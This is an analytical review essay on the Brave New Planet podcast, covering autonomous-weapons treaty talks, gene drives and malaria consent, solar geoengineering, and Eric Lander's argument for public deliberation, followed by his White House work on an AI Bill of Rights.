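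The treaty Wareham wanted does not exist. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so any one of these countries can block them. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the issue. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, took this as evidence of broad support for international controls. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots (2026), asked the convention's review conference in November to authorise negotiations on a binding protocol.

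A clear majority at the conference backed the idea. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, under the draft, countries would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, both phrases were gone because Russia had objected. The countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News describes the same outcome. Campaigners could now write a treaty outside the convention, without the main military powers, as they did with landmines.

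### How a gene drive copies itself

One country can veto a rule on weapons. Brave New Planet's *Reshaping Nature Through Gene Drives* (2020) explains why one country, or possibly one laboratory, could use a gene drive to make a change that spreads to neighbouring countries.

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random. The evolutionary geneticist Austin Burt proposed in 2003 that scientists could cheat this lottery by borrowing a trick from yeast, but the yeast enzyme cuts only one particular sequence of DNA. CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses, has an enzyme that scientists can direct to almost any sequence. A CRISPR gene drive works like this:

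1. A mosquito inherits a chromosome carrying the drive from one parent and an ordinary chromosome from the other.
2. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, the drive produces the cutting enzyme and a guide that leads it to the matching spot on the ordinary chromosome.
3. The enzyme cuts the ordinary chromosome there.
4. The cell repairs the cut by using the other chromosome as a template, and so copies in the drive.
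5. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, and nearly all the offspring inherit it.

If this mosquito has 100 offspring with an ordinary mate, about 100 of them carry the drive, where an ordinary gene would reach about 50. The difference grows quickly. Let q be the drive's share of all copies of that chromosome in a population. Assume that mating is random, copying always works and the drive does no harm to its carriers. The share in the next generation is then:

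q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) = 1 − (1 − q)²

Mixed carriers pass on an ordinary gene only half the time, so the second term is q(1 − q) and the share stays at q. A drive that starts at 1 percent reaches 15 percent after four generations, 47 percent after six and 92 percent after eight. Real drives spread more slowly, especially if they reduce fertility, and a badly repaired cut can leave a sequence that the enzyme no longer recognises.

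Burt's non-profit project, Target Malaria, aims to use a gene drive that makes mosquitoes produce mostly sons. Males don't bite, and a population with few females should crash. Lander says malaria kills more than 400,000 people a year, but the World Health Organization's recent estimates are nearer 600,000.

Kevin Esvelt was euphoric when he thought of using CRISPR to build gene drives, but he soon realised that a few escaped animals might spread a drive through a whole species. He has since designed a "daisy drive", which splits the machinery into a chain. Element A copies B, and B copies C, but nothing copies A, so A dwindles and the rest eventually stop spreading. He could also release a second drive to overwrite a faulty one, though he thinks scientists who had to do so would already have lost the public's trust.

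### Who must consent?

Zahra Moloo, a Kenyan journalist who made a film about Target Malaria's work in Burkina Faso, asks for "free, prior and informed consent". She wants sources independent of the project to inform the whole country, and perhaps the whole region. Most of the dozen or so people in her film said that nobody had told them about the research. She also doubts that Africa needs gene drives, since Algeria, Sri Lanka and Paraguay got rid of malaria without them. In a strong reply, the malaria researcher Dyann Wirth tells Lander that those countries had fewer cases or mosquitoes that spread malaria less efficiently, while in parts of Africa children carry the parasite for half the year.

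Abdoulaye Diabaté, who leads the research in Burkina Faso and nearly died of malaria as a child, says his team meets villagers, religious leaders and journalists. It has invented words for genetics in local languages and set up a way for people to make complaints. He doesn't think it can reach all 17 or 18 million people, or that they would all agree. Burt argues that informed consent belongs to medical treatment of individuals, whereas communities and governments decide on public health measures. Moloo relies on a 2018 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, but Lander checked the wording and found that it accepts either consent or the "approval and involvement" of local communities.

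Burt is right that individual consent can't work for an insect that bites everybody, because one person's refusal would decide for the whole village, but it doesn't follow that Target Malaria's own meetings are enough. Natalie Kofler, a molecular biologist, praises the project's openness but wants a neutral body to run the discussions, and says she is trying to create one. She rejects a ban on laboratory research.

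Esvelt has tried a more demanding approach on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, where he hopes to make mice immune to Lyme disease. He consulted residents before starting the research and held more than a dozen meetings. Many disliked mixing DNA from different species, which rules out a CRISPR drive, at least at first. This approach is easier there than it would be for malaria control in West Africa, because these are islands with a tradition of town meetings and Lyme disease rarely kills.

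In August 2025, Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria to stop all its work in the country, days after the team had released modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The project had never released gene-drive mosquitoes there. Neither Moloo's model of consent nor Burt's is much help where an unelected government can overrule both villagers and scientists.

Lander discloses his own interest in the subject near the end of the episode. He says that the Broad Institute co-owns some of the basic patents on CRISPR and has decided not to license them to companies for gene drives, "at least not yet". This disclosure would have been more useful in chapter three, where he explains CRISPR and mentions the Nobel Prize that two scientists had just won for it. He doesn't name them or say that the Broad was fighting their institutions over patents. Critics had already attacked his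 2016 essay on the history of CRISPR for appearing without a note about that dispute. Still, refusing to license the patents for gene drives costs the Broad possible income, and it gives a private institute some power over who may use the technology.

### Cooling the Earth with sulphur

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw nearly 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in June 1991. The gas formed tiny droplets that reflected some sunlight into space, and the average global temperature fell by about one degree Fahrenheit (half a degree Celsius) over the next fifteen months. In Brave New Planet, the Harvard physicist David Keith estimates that aircraft could begin to imitate this for a few billion dollars, compared with climate damage of around a trillion dollars a year. The eruption is good evidence that sulphur cools the planet briefly, but much weaker evidence about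 how decades of spraying would affect rainfall.

Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, explains that winds carry the particles around the world, so nobody can test the method over El Paso alone. If the particles gathered in one hemisphere, tropical rains could shift towards the other, causing droughts. After a worldwide trial, anyone who suffered a flood or a hurricane could blame the experiment, because scientists could not easily separate its effects from ordinary weather.

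The most serious danger is becoming dependent on the spraying. The particles fall out of the atmosphere within about two years, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for tens of thousands of years. If people kept burning fossil fuels while spraying, then stopped spraying because of a war or a depression, nearly all the warming the particles had masked would arrive within about ten years, which scientists call termination shock. Warming of four degrees Celsius in a decade would be more than ten times the recent pace. Raymond Pierrehumbert, an Oxford physicist who worked with McNutt on a report about the subject, calls the idea "wildly, howlingly barking mad", though he might accept it for a short period if emissions were already close to zero.

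The cost is low enough that one country could act alone. Pierrehumbert imagines a government deciding to spray because its elderly citizens are dying of heat, even if Canada's wheat harvest then fails. Other countries could shoot down the slow aircraft, or cancel the cooling by releasing powerful greenhouse gases. American intelligence agencies also feared unilateral action, and that fear was the original reason for the report.

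Varshini Prakash, a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, sees the technology as a distraction from cutting emissions. Keith agrees that opponents of climate action will misuse it this way and says he is "terrified" of that. But he thinks some government will consider spraying within decades and should understand the consequences before it does. Pierrehumbert replies that ignorance can be "a precious gift", as it would have been with nerve gas. Keith's argument is stronger, because the basic idea has been public since 1965, and a ban on research would leave governments knowing how to start spraying but not what its effects would be.

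Keith's own experiment, SCoPEx, would have released about a kilogram of particles from a balloon and measured how they spread. Pierrehumbert thought it was too small to answer the important questions but large enough to set a precedent for bigger trials. In 2021 the team cancelled an equipment test in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without having released any particles. A start-up called Make Sunsets launched sulphur balloons from Mexico in 2022 without asking anyone's permission, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban.

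Governments have since taken different approaches to geoengineering. The National Academies recommended a cautious American research programme in 2021, but Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida followed in 2025. Some supporters of those laws believed that aircraft were already spraying the public with chemicals. Keith had received a voicemail prompted by the same theory, which called him ten million times more evil than Hitler and Stalin. In 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research, including several small outdoor experiments.

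## The case for public deliberation and how the series was received

Lander ends every technology episode by leaving the decision to his listeners. He gives his reasons in the two conversations that open and close the series, with Malcolm Gladwell and Niala Boodhoo. They amount to an argument with four premises:

1. After the Second World War, the American public paid for research and mostly deferred to scientists, who delivered new knowledge and useful inventions. That bargain has frayed.
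2. Scientists can say what a technology makes possible, but not how people should use it.
3. People who accept the same facts and want the same things can still disagree about solutions.
4. If enough people discuss such questions in good faith, society will choose more wisely.

Lander concludes that these decisions belong to everyone.

The second premise is the most secure. Statisticians can work out how many false alarms a risk score will produce, but not how many a court should tolerate. The third is true of only some of Lander's guests. David Keith and Varshini Prakash both want to cut emissions and disagree about whether geoengineering research would get in the way. But Zahra Moloo and Dyann Wirth disagree about why some countries got rid of malaria, and Mary Wareham and Ronald Arkin disagree about what machines will be able to do. Better evidence could settle some of those disputes.

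In Brave New Planet's finale, Lander offers climate change as an example of common ground. He thinks most Americans could unite behind incentives for clean energy, similar to the military's early purchases of semiconductors when they were still too expensive for anyone else. In 2022, Congress passed roughly this kind of law, the Inflation Reduction Act. No Republican voted for it, and a Republican Congress cut back many of its tax credits in 2025.

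### Trust, doubt and stewards

Lander wants scientists to earn trust by showing the evidence, explaining their reasoning and admitting what nobody knows yet. He doesn't want to restore what he calls blind trust, which he associates with the 1950s and 1960s, when scientists in white coats expected people to believe them because they knew better. He also doubts that more science lessons are the right place to start, since that assumes people disagree out of ignorance. In his view, "scientists don't have a monopoly on the insights that are going to matter."

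He similarly divides doubt into cynical and empowered kinds. A cynical doubter dismisses science altogether because, for instance, diet studies keep contradicting each other. An empowered doubter tells the scientist, "I'm not going to believe you until you give me the evidence." Scientists treat each other's results this way, and Lander sees no reason the public shouldn't.

His example is the approval of a coronavirus vaccine. Pfizer had just announced good results in a press release with few details. Lander imagines the whole country sending questions to the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration, as in an "ask me anything" session on Reddit. He makes up a trial in which half of 40,000 volunteers receive the vaccine and half a placebo. The company waits until 95 people have fallen ill and finds that 90 of them had the placebo and five the vaccine. Because the groups are the same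 size, the vaccine has prevented 1 − 5/90, or about 94 percent, of the expected cases. People then ask about patients over seventy, side effects and how long protection lasts, and some of the answers are "we just don't know."

Part of this happened on 10 December 2020, when the FDA's outside advisers discussed the Pfizer vaccine in a meeting that anyone could watch online, with time for public comments, and backed it by 17 votes to 4. Openness alone did not keep Americans from splitting along party lines over whether to take the vaccine, but this is hardly a fair test of Lander's idea, because few people watch a day-long committee meeting.

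Boodhoo describes trust more realistically. When Lander brings up the leaflet that comes with a medicine, she answers that she just asks her mother, who is a pharmacist. Lander says that "most people don't have your mother," and that scientists and journalists must learn to explain things as clearly. But Boodhoo is relying on someone she has known all her life, without demanding hard evidence. She also says that people trust local journalists more than the national media. Earned trust may depend on relationships at least as much as on published data, and a question session with strangers can do little to build those relationships.

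Lander tells Boodhoo that he chose "stewards" deliberately. Religious conservatives and progressives both feel an obligation to look after the planet, so it was "a word that we didn't have to argue about," and people who start on the same side can then discuss what good stewards would do. The choice is clever, but people can agree on the word partly because it is so vague. Stewards could still disagree about whether people have the right to alter a wild species with a gene drive, even to save children from malaria. The word also suggests that everyone shares the responsibility, although a company that sells risk scores has far more control over them than a defendant does.

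### Do wiser choices follow?

Lander supports the fourth premise only with an analogy to cancer research. In the 1970s nobody understood cancer, but scientists each worked on a piece of the problem, and over the decades they found mutations that cause it and drugs that block some of their effects. He says society can make progress in the same way if "enough people" push. But cancer researchers can test a drug in a trial and abandon it if it fails, whereas nobody has a comparable test of whether a country has chosen wisely about autonomous weapons.

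Research on deliberation suggests that how people meet matters more than how many take part. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about sixty people from Colorado into groups of roughly six, each made up entirely of people from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups had mostly moved left and the Colorado Springs groups right, even in the answers people gave privately.

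James Fishkin of Stanford got nearly the opposite result with a method he calls deliberative polling. In 2019 his team invited a representative sample of American voters to Dallas, and 523 came for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in mixed groups with a moderator and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to return legally fell from 79 percent before the weekend to 40 percent afterwards. Democrats became less supportive of some of their own party's more expensive proposals, and the views of a control group that stayed at home changed much less.

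Organisers have used similar methods to discuss technologies covered in the series. In September 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions spent four days near Cambridge, England, as a citizens' jury on editing human embryos. Most voted for the British government to consider changing the law to allow it for serious conditions. Meta and Stanford held an online forum on AI in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants broadly accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations, as long as users know about it. The results of a second forum, with about 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, came out in 2025. Meta chose the subject of both forums and was not obliged to act on the results.

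These exercises can show that people learned something or changed their minds, but not that their new opinions were wiser. They are still much better evidence for Lander's position than his analogy, but he doesn't propose anything like them in the finale.

Public debates open to everyone have a poor record of representing the public. Britain held a national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, with more than 600 meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. Evaluators found far more outright opponents among those who completed the questionnaires than in a survey of the general public. Something similar may have happened in Boston, near Lander's own institute. *What the Boston School Bus Schedule Can Teach Us About AI* describes how parents pushed back when the city used an algorithm designed at MIT to set new school hours. The city dropped the plan. The old timetable had given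 richer and whiter schools more than their share of the popular start times, so the angriest parents did not necessarily speak for the families who would have gained from the change.

The dinner among friends that Lander recommends is more like the Boulder groups than the Dallas event. The guests will probably agree with one another already, and nobody provides balanced evidence or invites an expert from the other side. A book club or faith group may be a little more mixed. His advice to talk to people who have fought in a war or fled one is better, because they have experience that most listeners lack.

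None of these conversations leads to a decision. An email to a representative does reach someone with a vote, but the sender may not have discussed the issue with anyone, and after the gas-heater emails in California, officials may wonder whether a real person sent it. Ireland has linked public deliberation to a decision. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens, recruited by a polling company to reflect the population, voted by 64 percent to recommend that abortion be legal without restriction as to reason. A parliamentary committee studied the report, the government called a referendum, and 66 percent of voters agreed in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban. Lander's suggestions are good preparation for public deliberation, but without a similar route to a decision they are mostly civic education.

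### Who gets to speak

Most of Lander's guests are experts or officials, and he already knew several of them, including Ash Carter, Missy Cummings, Kate Crawford and Reid Hoffman. Brave New Planet's page of materials lists nine guests for the algorithms episode, five of whom worked for technology companies or invested in them. Nobody on the list appears as a defendant, patient or job applicant whom an algorithm had scored. Other episodes are better at including people with personal experience of the subject. Noelle Martin was the target of deepfakes, and Abdoulaye Diabaté had malaria as a child. But in the gene-drive episode, listeners learn about the villagers of Burkina Faso only from what Moloo and Diabaté report.

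Lander can fairly reply that his stated aim was to show thoughtful people who "argue with respect, occasionally even change their minds," not to settle anything. Lindsey Zuloaga did change her mind about outside audits. A programme with this aim needs a good range of arguments more than a representative panel, but experts may all leave out the same argument.

Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute with Crawford, made this point in a *Globe* companion piece headlined "Who am I to decide when algorithms should make important decisions?", which a blog reprinted as *The Reason People Targeted By Algorithms Should Decide How They Are Used* (Whittaker, 2020). She observes that people like her, with technical expertise and privileged jobs, are often asked when to let algorithms decide. She first wants to know, "Who should get to answer this question, and on what basis?" Democratic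 control, she writes, doesn't look like "a room full of experts and academics opining on hypothetical benevolent AI futures." That description is a little unkind to Lander, whose guests talk a good deal about harm, but in his episode he does put the question of when algorithms should decide mainly to experts.

Her main example is Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by the retailer Target. Shipt used to pay its shoppers $5 per order plus 7.5 percent of the bill, but in 2020 it began setting their pay with an algorithm that it refused to explain. Workers pooled their pay records, and Coworker.org published the results as *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020). Workers who suspected a cut were perhaps more likely to send in their records, so the true share may be lower. Whittaker also cites British students who protested against an algorithm that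 had marked down many of their exam grades, until the government withdrew it.

Whittaker concludes that the people most affected should decide whether anyone uses such systems at all. Her case is strongest at Shipt, where one side had all the information and the company's spokeswoman defended the new model as right "for the company." It is harder to apply to bail, where defendants, victims of crime and people who live near the court may want different things. Even at Shipt, most of the workers in the sample did not lose pay. Whittaker doesn't say how the affected people should settle their disagreements. The jury on embryo editing is one possible answer, since its members all had a personal stake but also heard evidence and voted.

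### What else the *Globe* published

The other companion piece on algorithms, *Predictions — Whether Algorithmic or Human — May Not Be Fair* (Goel, Nyarko and Sommers, 2020), discussed California's Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a system that relied on risk algorithms. It appeared on 2 November, the same day as the episode and the day before the vote. Voters rejected the measure by about 56 percent to 44. The American Bar Association read the result both as strong support for cash bail and as a sign of the debate about risk scores. The two are hard to separate, because bail companies and civil rights groups that distrusted the algorithms both campaigned against the measure. Unlike Lander's dinners, which offer discussion without a decision, the vote produced a decision, but a yes or no could not show what voters thought about algorithms.

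The two pieces on weapons fill a gap in the podcast, where Wareham never answers Arkin. In her article for the *Globe*, which Human Rights Watch also published, she challenges his claim that robots might behave more ethically than soldiers. She argues that programmers, manufacturers and soldiers could all escape liability when a machine kills unlawfully. She adds that none of the nine United Nations meetings since 2014 had spent much time on better programming as a solution. Her last argument is weak, because diplomats may neglect a good idea.

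Arkin (2020), in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, argues that a soldier may shoot early to stay alive, but a robot has no right of self-defence, so its commander can make it wait and risk losing it. Robots could also watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes. Arkin still supports a moratorium until someone shows that autonomous weapons are safe and effective, and a ban if they can't reduce civilian deaths. He and Wareham are therefore closer on what governments should do now than the episode suggests. On the day both articles came out, Wareham's was fourth and Arkin's fifth on the *Globe*'s list of most-read opinion pieces.

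MIT News lists articles that other guests wrote for the paper. In one on deepfakes, Francesca Panetta and two colleagues call for "a shared commitment to human rights and dignity" against misinformation. In another, Kevin Esvelt asks for public standards to determine "whether, when, and how" scientists should do research that could affect everyone. That would involve the public before the experiment, earlier than most of Lander's suggestions would.

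### Recommendations and ratings

Nearly everyone who praised the series in public had some connection to it. Hoffman (2020), one of the guests, recommended it in *Eric Lander’s great new podcast Brave New Planet* on the day it started. Another guest, evidently Diabaté, wrote on Target Malaria's website that the gene-drive episode "does a great job at engaging listeners" and presents opponents as well as supporters. The Gene Drive Network, which brings together organisations interested in gene-drive research, announced the same episode in a short, neutral notice.

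Chipman's guide at MIT, where Lander was a professor, calls the episodes "beautifully produced and rich in content" and recommends Lander's online biology course as further study. The university's course listing mostly repeats the makers' description of the podcast. Both would help a teacher use the podcast, but they don't show that any teacher did.

Listeners rated the series highly, with an average of 4.5 out of 5 from 620 ratings on four platforms, according to Podnews, a news service about podcasting. On Apple Podcasts in the United States, it had 4.4 from 434 ratings in October 2024. Some of the Apple reviews were more enthusiastic than the scores. A 74-year-old who had taken Lander's online course titled a review "Prof Lander for Nobel" and asked how to donate to the Broad. But people who choose a podcast and then rate it were probably well disposed to it from the start. The ratings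 also don't show whether anyone went on to hold a discussion or write to a politician, as Lander wanted.

Independent reviews, awards and scholarly citations are very hard to find. The series seems to have reached an appreciative audience but drawn little criticism from people unconnected with its makers. Whittaker's article remains the most useful challenge to it.

### Lander in the White House

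On 15 January 2021, less than two months after the finale, President-elect Biden chose Lander as his science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and gave the post cabinet rank for the first time. He also sent Lander a letter with five questions about the future of American science, modelled on Franklin Roosevelt's 1944 letter to the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush's reply helped establish the postwar bargain that Lander wanted to renew.

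In October 2021, Lander and his deputy, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, called for a "bill of rights" for a world full of AI in *Wired*. They suggested that people should have a right to know when an algorithm influences a decision about their civil rights, a right to meaningful recourse if it harms them, and protection from systems that nobody had properly audited. Martha Minow, Julia Angwin and Rashida Richardson had argued for similar measures in the algorithms episode, and Richardson joined Lander's office in 2021. But civil rights groups and researchers, including Nelson, had worked on these questions for years, so there is no good reason to credit the podcast with the policy.

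Lander resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation found credible evidence that he had mistreated staff. Nelson took over the leadership of the office and published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that October. It has five principles:

- AI systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over their data.
- They should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them.
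- They should be able to reach a human instead, where appropriate.

Nelson's office had asked the public for comments and held panel discussions and listening sessions, which gave people a more direct way to reach officials than a book club does. Officials still wrote the text, and it was not binding.

Some of the *Blueprint*'s ideas briefly gained more force. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the following March the White House budget office told federal agencies to test systems that could affect people's rights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration took the *Blueprint* off the White House website. His budget office replaced the agency instructions that April, but kept requirements for testing, human oversight and appeals in "high-impact" uses. It also told agencies to seek feedback from users and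 the public where appropriate. These rules apply only to the federal government, so they don't help a defendant in a Wisconsin court or a Shipt worker who wants to know how the company calculates her pay.
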